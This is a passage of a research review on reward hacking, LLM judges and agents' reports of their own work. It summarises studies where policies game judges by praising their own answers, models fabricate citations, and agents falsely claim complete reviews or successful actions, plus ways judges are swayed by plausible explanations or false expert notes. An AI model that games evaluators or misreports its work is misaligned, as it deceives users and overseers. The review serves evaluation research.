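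The researchers then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

In the next test, they kept the new model and the reasoning but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But they had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. The newer model, the reasoning or some smaller change must have removed the hacking even with the text missing. This contradicts their summary, where they attribute the hacking entirely to missing information.

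Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more strictly than the original claim did. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance fits that description, even if Chandna and colleagues wouldn't count it as reward hacking.

Another limit is that the rebuttal reran only one of the three setups. It also had no human evaluators, so we don't know whether the corrected policy's wrong answers are more or less persuasive than before. The policy could be more accurate overall and still be more misleading in the 28% of cases where it is wrong.

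In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't rerun this task. Its reward depended at least partly on correctness, because a program had to run and pass two tests. This result is therefore probably the better evidence that a policy learns to satisfy a partial check without doing the whole job, although the truncated descriptions may have exaggerated the effect.

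Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information, since people who supervise models can't read everything either. This fairly describes some supervision, including that of their own evaluators, who had three minutes for a passage that would take most people far longer to read. But Wen and colleagues had presented the training as a standard pipeline. The story is missing from an appendix's list of what the reward model received, and the paper doesn't discuss the omission. The first author also pointed to earlier work in which judges couldn't see the full story, but those judges had other information to check the arguments against.

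The experiment is good evidence that a model learns to argue when its evaluator has no access to the facts and the model has little more. It is weak evidence about a model that could find the right answer. The rise to 72% suggests that such a model will mostly learn to give correct answers when they are easier to support.

### Reasoning judges and their blind spots

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing even when it has a policy's full output. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used the imitators' scores as the reward for training three policies.

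Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, and policies trained against them eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Other judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against these judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had earned these scores partly by stating that their own answers were good.

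The method also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 graded, a policy built on the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The two policies built on Qwen models scored much lower, so the effect depends partly on the starting model. Liu and colleagues also rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn about the pattern, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

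The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how they would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first, using written criteria for each request, had an agreement of 89.7, where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 89.3. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for policies trained against the first judge and rose for policies trained against the second, probably because trained policies write answers that the fixed set doesn't contain.

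A second LLM judge is therefore a weak check on the first, because a policy can learn to exploit a weakness that both share. Liu and colleagues had no human evaluators, and a person reading these outputs would probably have noticed the problem, as the researchers did. But in large-scale training, people read only a small fraction of a policy's outputs.

### Citations that nobody opens

An evaluator who never opens a source gives an invented citation the same credit as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training has taught models to exploit this, and registered predictions before running any model. The study used 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third asked about work that doesn't exist.

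Twelve open models answered every question. They came from three families, each at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after preference training, and the final release. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt that asks for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
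| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After any later training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, the largest effect in the study. Longer answers have more room for citations, but length explains only part of the rise. When Naboulsi asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the trained models fabricated in about 45% of answers, 28 points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

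The base models rarely cited anything, and mostly stopped altogether when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall among them doesn't mean they were more careful. Naboulsi later added three models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The gap between base and trained models shrank to 41.5 points, but the rise in the trained models hardly changed.

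Counting an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is invented also inflates the effect. If each citation has a 40% chance of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with one citation is counted as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two 64% of the time. A model that obeys the request for two citations will therefore look worse even if it is no more likely to invent each one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the larger set of models, the effect shrank a good deal but didn't disappear.

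The registered prediction about training stages failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise fastest on questions with obscure sources, where a model probably can't recall the source but an evaluator would expect one to exist. That pattern would have suggested that models fabricate where evaluators reward it. Fabrication on these questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as fast on questions with well-known sources. With the original twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted difference. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

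Most of the rise in fabrication appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after preference training, and they didn't increase further in the final release. No reward model scores a model's attempts during supervised fine-tuning, so an evaluator's rewards can't directly explain that part of the rise, although developers may have used an evaluator to choose the training examples.

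Naboulsi also tested what a careless evaluator would reward, using a simple preference model given only surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the names looked. The model scored the final release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, because nearly all of those pairs were ties. Plausible-looking details added almost nothing, so the model was rewarding quantity. The test does not show what the developers' own reward models favoured.

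The absolute rates are uncertain. An LLM judge with web search decided most of the doubtful cases. On a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, it caught 78% of the invented citations, and about 78% of the citations it called invented really were. No second person checked the labels. The comparison between base and trained models is more reliable. The main effect rose from 33.5 to 47.8 points after a correction for citations that an earlier database check had wrongly accepted as real, but it had the same direction in all three subjects even before the correction.

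Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that trained models follow instructions. If a user asks for two sources and the model knows of none, a model that always complies will invent them, even if no evaluator rewarded it for that. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward. For example, developers could train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for every citation and the second only for citations that exist, and then compare how often each invents citations.

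## Can a judge rely on what an agent says about its own work?

An agent's claim of success is often weak evidence that it succeeded, because many agents make the same claim when they fail. One computer-operating agent claimed success almost as often after failing as after succeeding. LLM judges still give credit for such claims, and for plausible explanations in general. But hiding everything an agent writes may not be a good fix, because its reasoning during the work can contain signs of trouble that its final message leaves out.

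### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaims, which are reports of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each asking an agent to review a folder of files. The tasks are planning a software team's work from its backlog, checking mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within every model's context window, so an agent could have read them all. The prompt asked agents to describe the scope of their review.

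Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers computed coverage from the tool calls, counting a file as touched if a call had shown the agent at least one line that appears in that file and nowhere else in the folder. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't touched.

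The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each folder, to see what the agents missed.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

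Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed it was complete or didn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 always addressed its coverage, but falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in another 54.

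The claim of complete review was true in at most 366 of 775 cases, or 47%, because only 366 runs touched every file.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses mostly came from not reading. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim hides these misses from the user. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects, but they had warned their users. The 1.8-fold difference pools all the tasks and models, so it may partly reflect which tasks agents tended to leave unfinished.

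The definition of a touched file is very lenient. An agent could search a folder for one word, see a single line from each file, and claim to have reviewed everything without counting as an overclaimer. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. The 67.9% therefore underestimates how many reviews were incomplete, and the 409 false claims are probably an undercount. A stricter rule could raise or lower the 80.4%, because it would count more reviews as incomplete, and their reports might be honest or misleading.

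The tasks are less conservative. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and spread the evidence for defects across several files, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The rates come from long, tedious reviews, and agents probably overclaim less on short tasks.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do part of the job. Requiring delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file, but it did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. Each of the six models tested failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of its incomplete reviews.

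According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed similar false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

### False reports in other settings

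*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents serve customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program checks the final state of the database to decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani calls a run a false success if it failed but the agent's last message claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks.

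In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, so they may discover a false claim during the conversation. This could plausibly explain the low rate, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis. Only one of the three domains works this way, it produced just 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in many ways.

The rate also ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's rate was high despite its extended reasoning. It often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

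Reports from real work have similar problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from developers' conversations with coding agents and compared them with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also tested a detector on 2,356 claims from the reports, and its published scores imply that about a fifth of those claims were false or unsupported. Most of the affected reports therefore mixed accurate claims with false or unsupported ones.

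Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. The others misreported a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unsupported technical explanation. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. In another, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that covered the previous version.

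An evaluator who asked either agent for evidence would have received a real test or health-check result that didn't support the claim. Evidence that an agent collects while working can also be unrepresentative. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and gave the builders a few sample cases to practise on. Among the agents built from scratch, those that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the practice cases averaged 9.9 on cases their builders had not seen.

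Correcting a false report also takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, handling the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few much longer cases raised the average time, and the median was 5.6 minutes.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that operates a computer by mouse, keyboard and code on 361 desktop tasks. The system, which uses the model Qwen3.7-Plus, failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. On six of the other seven, it ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped it on the last. The part of the system that carried out the tasks had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

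A weaker open model with 7 billion parameters declared failure 142 times on the same tasks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the two agents also differ in training and software. The weaker agent made no success claim in 147 runs, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit, so most of its declarations of failure probably came from runs that had used up their steps. The stronger system also screened tasks in a separate stage before work began, and that stage correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks.

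Strong models don't always claim success when they fail. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot and could not see whether a hidden program had marked the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34% of its failed attempts with the benchmark's standard software and 27% with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents.

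### Why the rates differ

The studies use different denominators, and the ranking changes when they share one.

| Setting | Share of failed or incomplete runs with a false or misleading report | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| File review (Smyth and colleagues) | 80% | 55% |
| Operating a computer, stronger agent (Kumar and colleagues) | 90% | 18% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 (Lyu and colleagues) | 27% to 34% | 15% to 17% |
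| Airline and retail service (Advani) | 45% to 48% | 10% |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra (Lyu and colleagues) | 15% | 4% |
| Telecom service (Advani) | 3% | 0.4% |

The computer-operating system had the highest rate of false claims among failures, but it failed only a fifth of its tasks. The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to check every piece of work, and the middle column is the relevant one for predicting whether an agent will admit a failure. The 37% that Yang and colleagues found in real coding sessions doesn't belong in the middle column because they examined reports on both successful and unsuccessful work.

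The studies also count different things as false. Yang and colleagues checked every claim in a report, so one wrong number made an otherwise accurate summary count as false. Advani looked only at whether the last message claimed the agent had completed an action, so an agent that completed the task but misdescribed how would not count. Smyth and colleagues counted only the files and ignored the quality of the work.

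The type of task probably matters too. Advani also studied AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. Among failed runs in which the agent declared an outcome, it falsely claimed success in 65% of shopping runs and 95% of music runs. Advani suggests that failures are harder to hide when a task requires an order or a payment. This fits the low telecom rate, though all four models in the AppWorld runs are now old.

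### What a claim of success is worth

A claim of success is informative only if agents make it more often after succeeding than after failing. Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld declared success whenever they finished, regardless of the result. For their finished runs, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it doesn't help a judge tell whether the run succeeded.

The two computer-operating agents show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a report's worth.

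| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims success when it succeeds | 92% | 85% |
| Claims success when it fails | 90% | 48% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 1.8 |
| Chance of success before the claim | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Chance of success after the claim | 80.7% | 44.9% |

The stronger agent's claims were right far more often, but only because it succeeded far more often. Hearing one should raise a judge's confidence by less than half a percentage point. The weaker agent's claims were more informative, even though most were wrong. The 20 early refusals probably account for most of the stronger agent's successes without a claim. If so, its ratio on the tasks it attempted is closer to 1.1, which is still very low.

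On the robot tasks, models claimed success after 88% to 98% of their successful attempts. GPT-6 Astra also claimed success after three of its 20 failures, so its claim had a ratio of about 6 and should raise a judge's confidence from 73% to about 94%. The ratio for Claude Opus 5 was about 3. These claims are useful evidence, although 20 failures is a small sample for estimating GPT-6 Astra's ratio. If an evaluator rewarded the claims without checking them, training would tend to make them uninformative, as it would the word "certain" in the earlier example.

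The length of an agent's run can be more informative to a judge than the agent's claim about its work. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the stronger agent's claims were right 88% of the time when made within the first ten steps, but only 41% of the time when made after more than fifty. The number of tokens the agent wrote also predicted failure fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80.

### What judges make of these reports

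Advani asked five LLM judges whether a sample of the tau2-bench runs had succeeded. No judge had an AUC above 0.65 at separating false successes from true ones with any of the several prompts tried. Giving the judges the benchmark's task specification did not help. Three judges were much more likely to call a run complete if the agent claimed success in its last message than if it admitted failure, with a gap of 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

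Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that reports failure has usually failed. The test was also unusually hard for any judge that gives weight to wording, because Advani selected the false successes, but not the true ones, for their confident closing messages.

The closing message explains only part of the judges' poor performance. When Advani deleted it, four of the five judges improved, but by no more than 0.08, and the best reached only 0.64. The judges also had trouble telling from the rest of the trajectory whether the agent had done the task. All five are older models, so current judges may do better.

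A simple classifier trained on the words in the closing messages did much better, with an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people checked the 10% of runs each method rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples from these services. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUC fell to about 0.7.

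A judge that reads only the final reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. Mohammadi (2026) showed this in *trajectory-judge* by inserting such faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the original runs at the same rates because it saw the same text. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

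These results look much better than Advani's, probably because Mohammadi's faults were single changes in a tightly controlled setting, and a careful reader could find them in the record. Advani studied the agents' own failures, and a judge had to work out what the correct final state should have been.

A trajectory includes the agent's account of what it is doing, which can also mislead a judge. Khalifa and colleagues found in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) that changing only an agent's narration made judges accept more failed runs as successes.

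### A plausible explanation makes judges more lenient

Explanations have a similar effect when the judge can check the answer for itself. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini. Each judge saw every answer both on its own and with various supporting explanations.

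| What accompanies the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that led to the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges accept more wrong answers and more right ones. In signal-detection terms, the judges became more lenient, with the average criterion falling by 0.39 to 0.45. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, rose by less than 0.1, which chance could explain.

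The change barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The danger in training is that a policy could earn a higher score by adding a justification to every answer, right or wrong.

Two controls suggest that the judges notice whether an explanation matches the answer and don't just react to extra text. A vacuous explanation that could accompany any answer made them slightly stricter. An explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, raising the share of right answers they rejected by 31 percentage points. Matching the answer is a weak test, however, because a language model can write a matching explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

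Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasive techniques and found that deliberate persuasion added nothing. The techniques that other models rated as more rhetorical were no more effective than the others. An evaluator that screened out pushy language would therefore miss most of the problem.

When open models saw an explanation, they rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers, a larger drop than in proprietary models. Two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Luna also accepted more right answers, so it seems to have used the explanations as evidence. But on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, explanations made Luna more lenient too.

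Persuasive arguments also made judges less likely to reject wrong answers on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93% of the time. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers, but only 77% when those answers came with a persuasive argument.

Marking the image made the judges even less likely to reject wrong answers. In the second set, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came with no explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the judges rejected 50.3%. The box correctly located an object in the image, but it didn't show that the object answered the question.

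Instructions helped some judges. Telling them to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 23 percentage points but lowered another's by 1, so a developer would need to test it on the judge they planned to use.

### What a judge loses without the reasoning

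One response is to hide the reasoning and show the judge only the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by showing judges either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that got only 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. The acceptance rates below follow from the shares of errors they report.

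| Judge | Verdicts correct: answer only, with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted: answer only, with reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer only, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2%, 33.2% | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4%, 76.2% | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8%, 84.0% | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% |

The reasoning misled the weakest judge but made the two stronger ones more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found many errors that it had missed when it saw only the answer. Without the reasoning, this judge would have accepted more than three times as many wrong answers.

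But both stronger judges also rejected many more right answers. By the signal-detection measure, Claude's discrimination fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 and DeepSeek's from 1.5 to 1.4. They seem to have become stricter without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which helped because most of the answers were wrong. If 80% had been right, the same change would have lowered Claude's accuracy from about 87% to 63%. On a second set of factual questions, the reasoning reduced both judges' accuracy.

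The judges were also sensitive to how fluent the reasoning was. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o then accepted 18% of the answers, down from 49%, and DeepSeek accepted 1%, down from 24%, although the answers were the same and nearly half were right. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. A policy that learns to write fluently could therefore gain an advantage over one that reasons equally well but writes less tidily. These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and judges that work through the problem might make better use of the reasoning they are shown.

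The case for keeping the reasoning is stronger with agents, because they sometimes describe a problem while they work and leave it out of the final message. In one failed run, the computer-operating agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that it had finished. Kumar and colleagues searched for 16 kinds of phrase that signal trouble or a change of approach. At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, compared with 1.02 for the claim of success. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, which explains part of the difference. A judge that saw only the final message would miss these phrases and still see the claim of success, which is the least informative part of the text.

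Kumar and colleagues recommend never training an agent against a monitor that checks for such phrases. The agent could easily learn to avoid them, and its reasoning would then be no more informative than its final claim.

A judge can also keep the agent's report and check each statement in it against the record. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using GPT-6 Astra with guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found. FaithDetector found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model, given the same records but simply asked to find unfaithful claims, found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

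In one report, an agent claimed to have added infinite scrolling to a list, but its code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch and the simpler version did not. Part of the overall improvement may come from the guidance matching the researchers' labelling rules, since the same team wrote both.

Such a detector is also limited to what the agent left in the record. If an agent writes "all tests pass" without having run them, the record shows that the claim is unsupported, but not whether the code works. Somebody has to run the tests to find that out.

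## Does a judge that can check for itself stop deferring?

No, tool-using judges still abandon correct verdicts when a note claims that an expert disagrees, often after finding the evidence that contradicts the note. A judge can run the right checks and then give the results too little weight, although *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such judges, expects their own checks to inform the verdict.

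### One sentence from an expert

Brown and colleagues gave four judges the full trajectory of each agent run and tools for inspecting what the agent had left behind. They told the judges to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. The runs came from five datasets, covering databases, file organisation, web research, terminal work and software bugs. Each dataset has an automatic check that supplies the correct verdict.

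Each judge assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process after adding a note to the judge's instructions that falsely claimed a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the expert had supposedly determined that the agent left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the expert had supposedly determined that the agent met them all.

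In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. When the judge was given no note about the result, it counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required fields, compared some of them with the source data, and passed the run with 99% confidence. After reading a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, it made the same checks, found all 200 rows and wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then tried to reconcile this with the expert's claim, ran a few more checks, and failed the run with 70% confidence, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment" in its explanation.

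The judge could reasonably have moved somewhat towards the expert's view. By Bayes' rule, a judge that is 99% sure of success should drop to about 92% when a reviewer who is right 90% of the time reports a failure. To end up 70% sure of failure, it would need a reviewer who is right about 99.6% of the time. A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide, but the note didn't include any track record for the expert.

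The table pools the five datasets, with about 980 runs per judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy if only false notes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 47.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with a false one. Its harmful flip rate averaged 40% across the datasets, which matches the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%". Individual results ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the Qwen figure is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet may have had an advantage on the software and terminal tasks, because the agent in those runs was also Sonnet 4.6. On the other three datasets, Sonnet's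 harmful flip rate was 21%, about half of Opus's 40% average.

A much weaker note, whose author claimed no expertise and admitted to having only skimmed the run, still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some flips in both conditions are probably random, since the majority verdict from three runs can change without any note.

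### What makes a note persuasive

To find out which features of a note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs from three of the datasets and a list of seven or nine possible error types. Sonnet marked the errors it found, then repeated the task with a note naming every type on the list. The score was the percentage of initially unmarked types that Sonnet marked the second time, so 100% would mean that it accepted the whole list.

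| Feature varied | Version of the note | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States that the run contains the errors | 65.2% |
| | Asks the judge to verify whether it does | 21.6% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "Likely" | 40.9% |
| | "Possibly" | 21.9% |
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | No source named | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier LLM judge | 38.1% |

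Stating the errors as fact had about three times the effect of asking the judge to look for them, and "definitely" had about three times the effect of "possibly". Attributing the statement to an expert added less, because the statement had most of the same effect without attribution. The strongest note scored 77% when it was in the judge's instructions but 43% when it appeared as a message in the agent's trajectory.

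These scores measure how far Sonnet's judgments moved, not how often it was wrong. The runs had all failed, so some of the errors it added may have been real. Only one judge took part, though the ranking of sources fits the earlier finding that models answering exam questions follow a physician more than a medical student.

On four of the five datasets in the main experiment, notes claiming failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes claiming success. On databases, notes claiming failure overturned 61% of correct verdicts and notes claiming success overturned 34%. On web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. On the software tasks, notes claiming success had the higher rate, 36% compared with 21%.

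*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that false reassurance harmed models' security audits of code more than false alarms did. The models received notes in the style of a code analysis program. Some notes falsely claimed that a safety check was present, and others falsely claimed that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models in a replication. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations tested.

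The difference probably comes from how specific the notes were. An alarm that a particular check is missing shows the model where to look, and the model can refute the alarm by finding the check. A claim that an agent left "some" requirements unmet gives the judge nothing specific to refute, and the judge can nearly always find a detail to call a failure. Reassurance about a particular line of code gives a model a reason to skip that line. In its answers, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually tell that a claim was false once it checked.

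### Over-trust, invented support and stopping early

Brown and colleagues took a sample of harmful flips and used three language models to compare the judge's work with and without the note and to sort the flips by cause.

Over-trust was the most common cause of harmful flips in the Claude judges, accounting for 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's. In these cases, the judge found the evidence for the correct verdict but changed its verdict anyway. Sometimes it openly deferred, as in the database example, and sometimes it reinterpreted a minor detail. For example, one agent called a Chinese fiddle a huqin, the name of a family of instruments, while the museum used the more specific name erhu. The judge accepted "huqin" when there was no note, but failed the run because of it when a note was included.

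In other cases, the judge invented support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that a hidden checker would probably look in a different folder.

Judges also stopped before making a decisive check. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had analysed 12 made-up ones. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real data and scored the work 25 out of 100. With a note that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and scored it 95.

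Most of the Claude judges' failures came after they had found the right evidence, so better tools alone would probably not fix them. The two open models had a more even mix of failures.

The exact shares are uncertain. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips, and the language models agreed with their majority label 74% of the time. The people found nine cases of invented support and the models found 26, so the models probably overcounted such cases. Over-trust also includes close calls, such as the huqin case, where one of the judge's three runs without a note also failed the work.

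A recorded verdict can contradict a judge's findings without any outside pressure. *AJ-Bench* (2026), the source of three of the five datasets, describes a case in which a judge correctly found that an agent had never created a required file, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The cause was probably technical, such as the judge running out of tokens or software reading the wrong part of its output. Comparing verdicts with and without the note helps separate such faults from deference.

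### Does more investigation help?

The Claude judges made more harmful flips in runs where they took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlations were negative for the open models, at −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem, but their data can't establish that.

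The judges chose how many turns to take, and they probably took more on difficult runs, where the evidence was less clear and a note could more easily change the verdict. The conflict can also cause the extra work, as in the database example, where the judge ran more checks because its findings disagreed with the expert. The correlations are also weak, accounting for only about 1% to 7% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped.

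A better test would randomly assign judges different amounts of investigation. Researchers have run similar tests by varying reasoning, and the results conflict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched reasoning on and off in a small Qwen model. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, the judge's consistency was 87% without reasoning and 92% with it.

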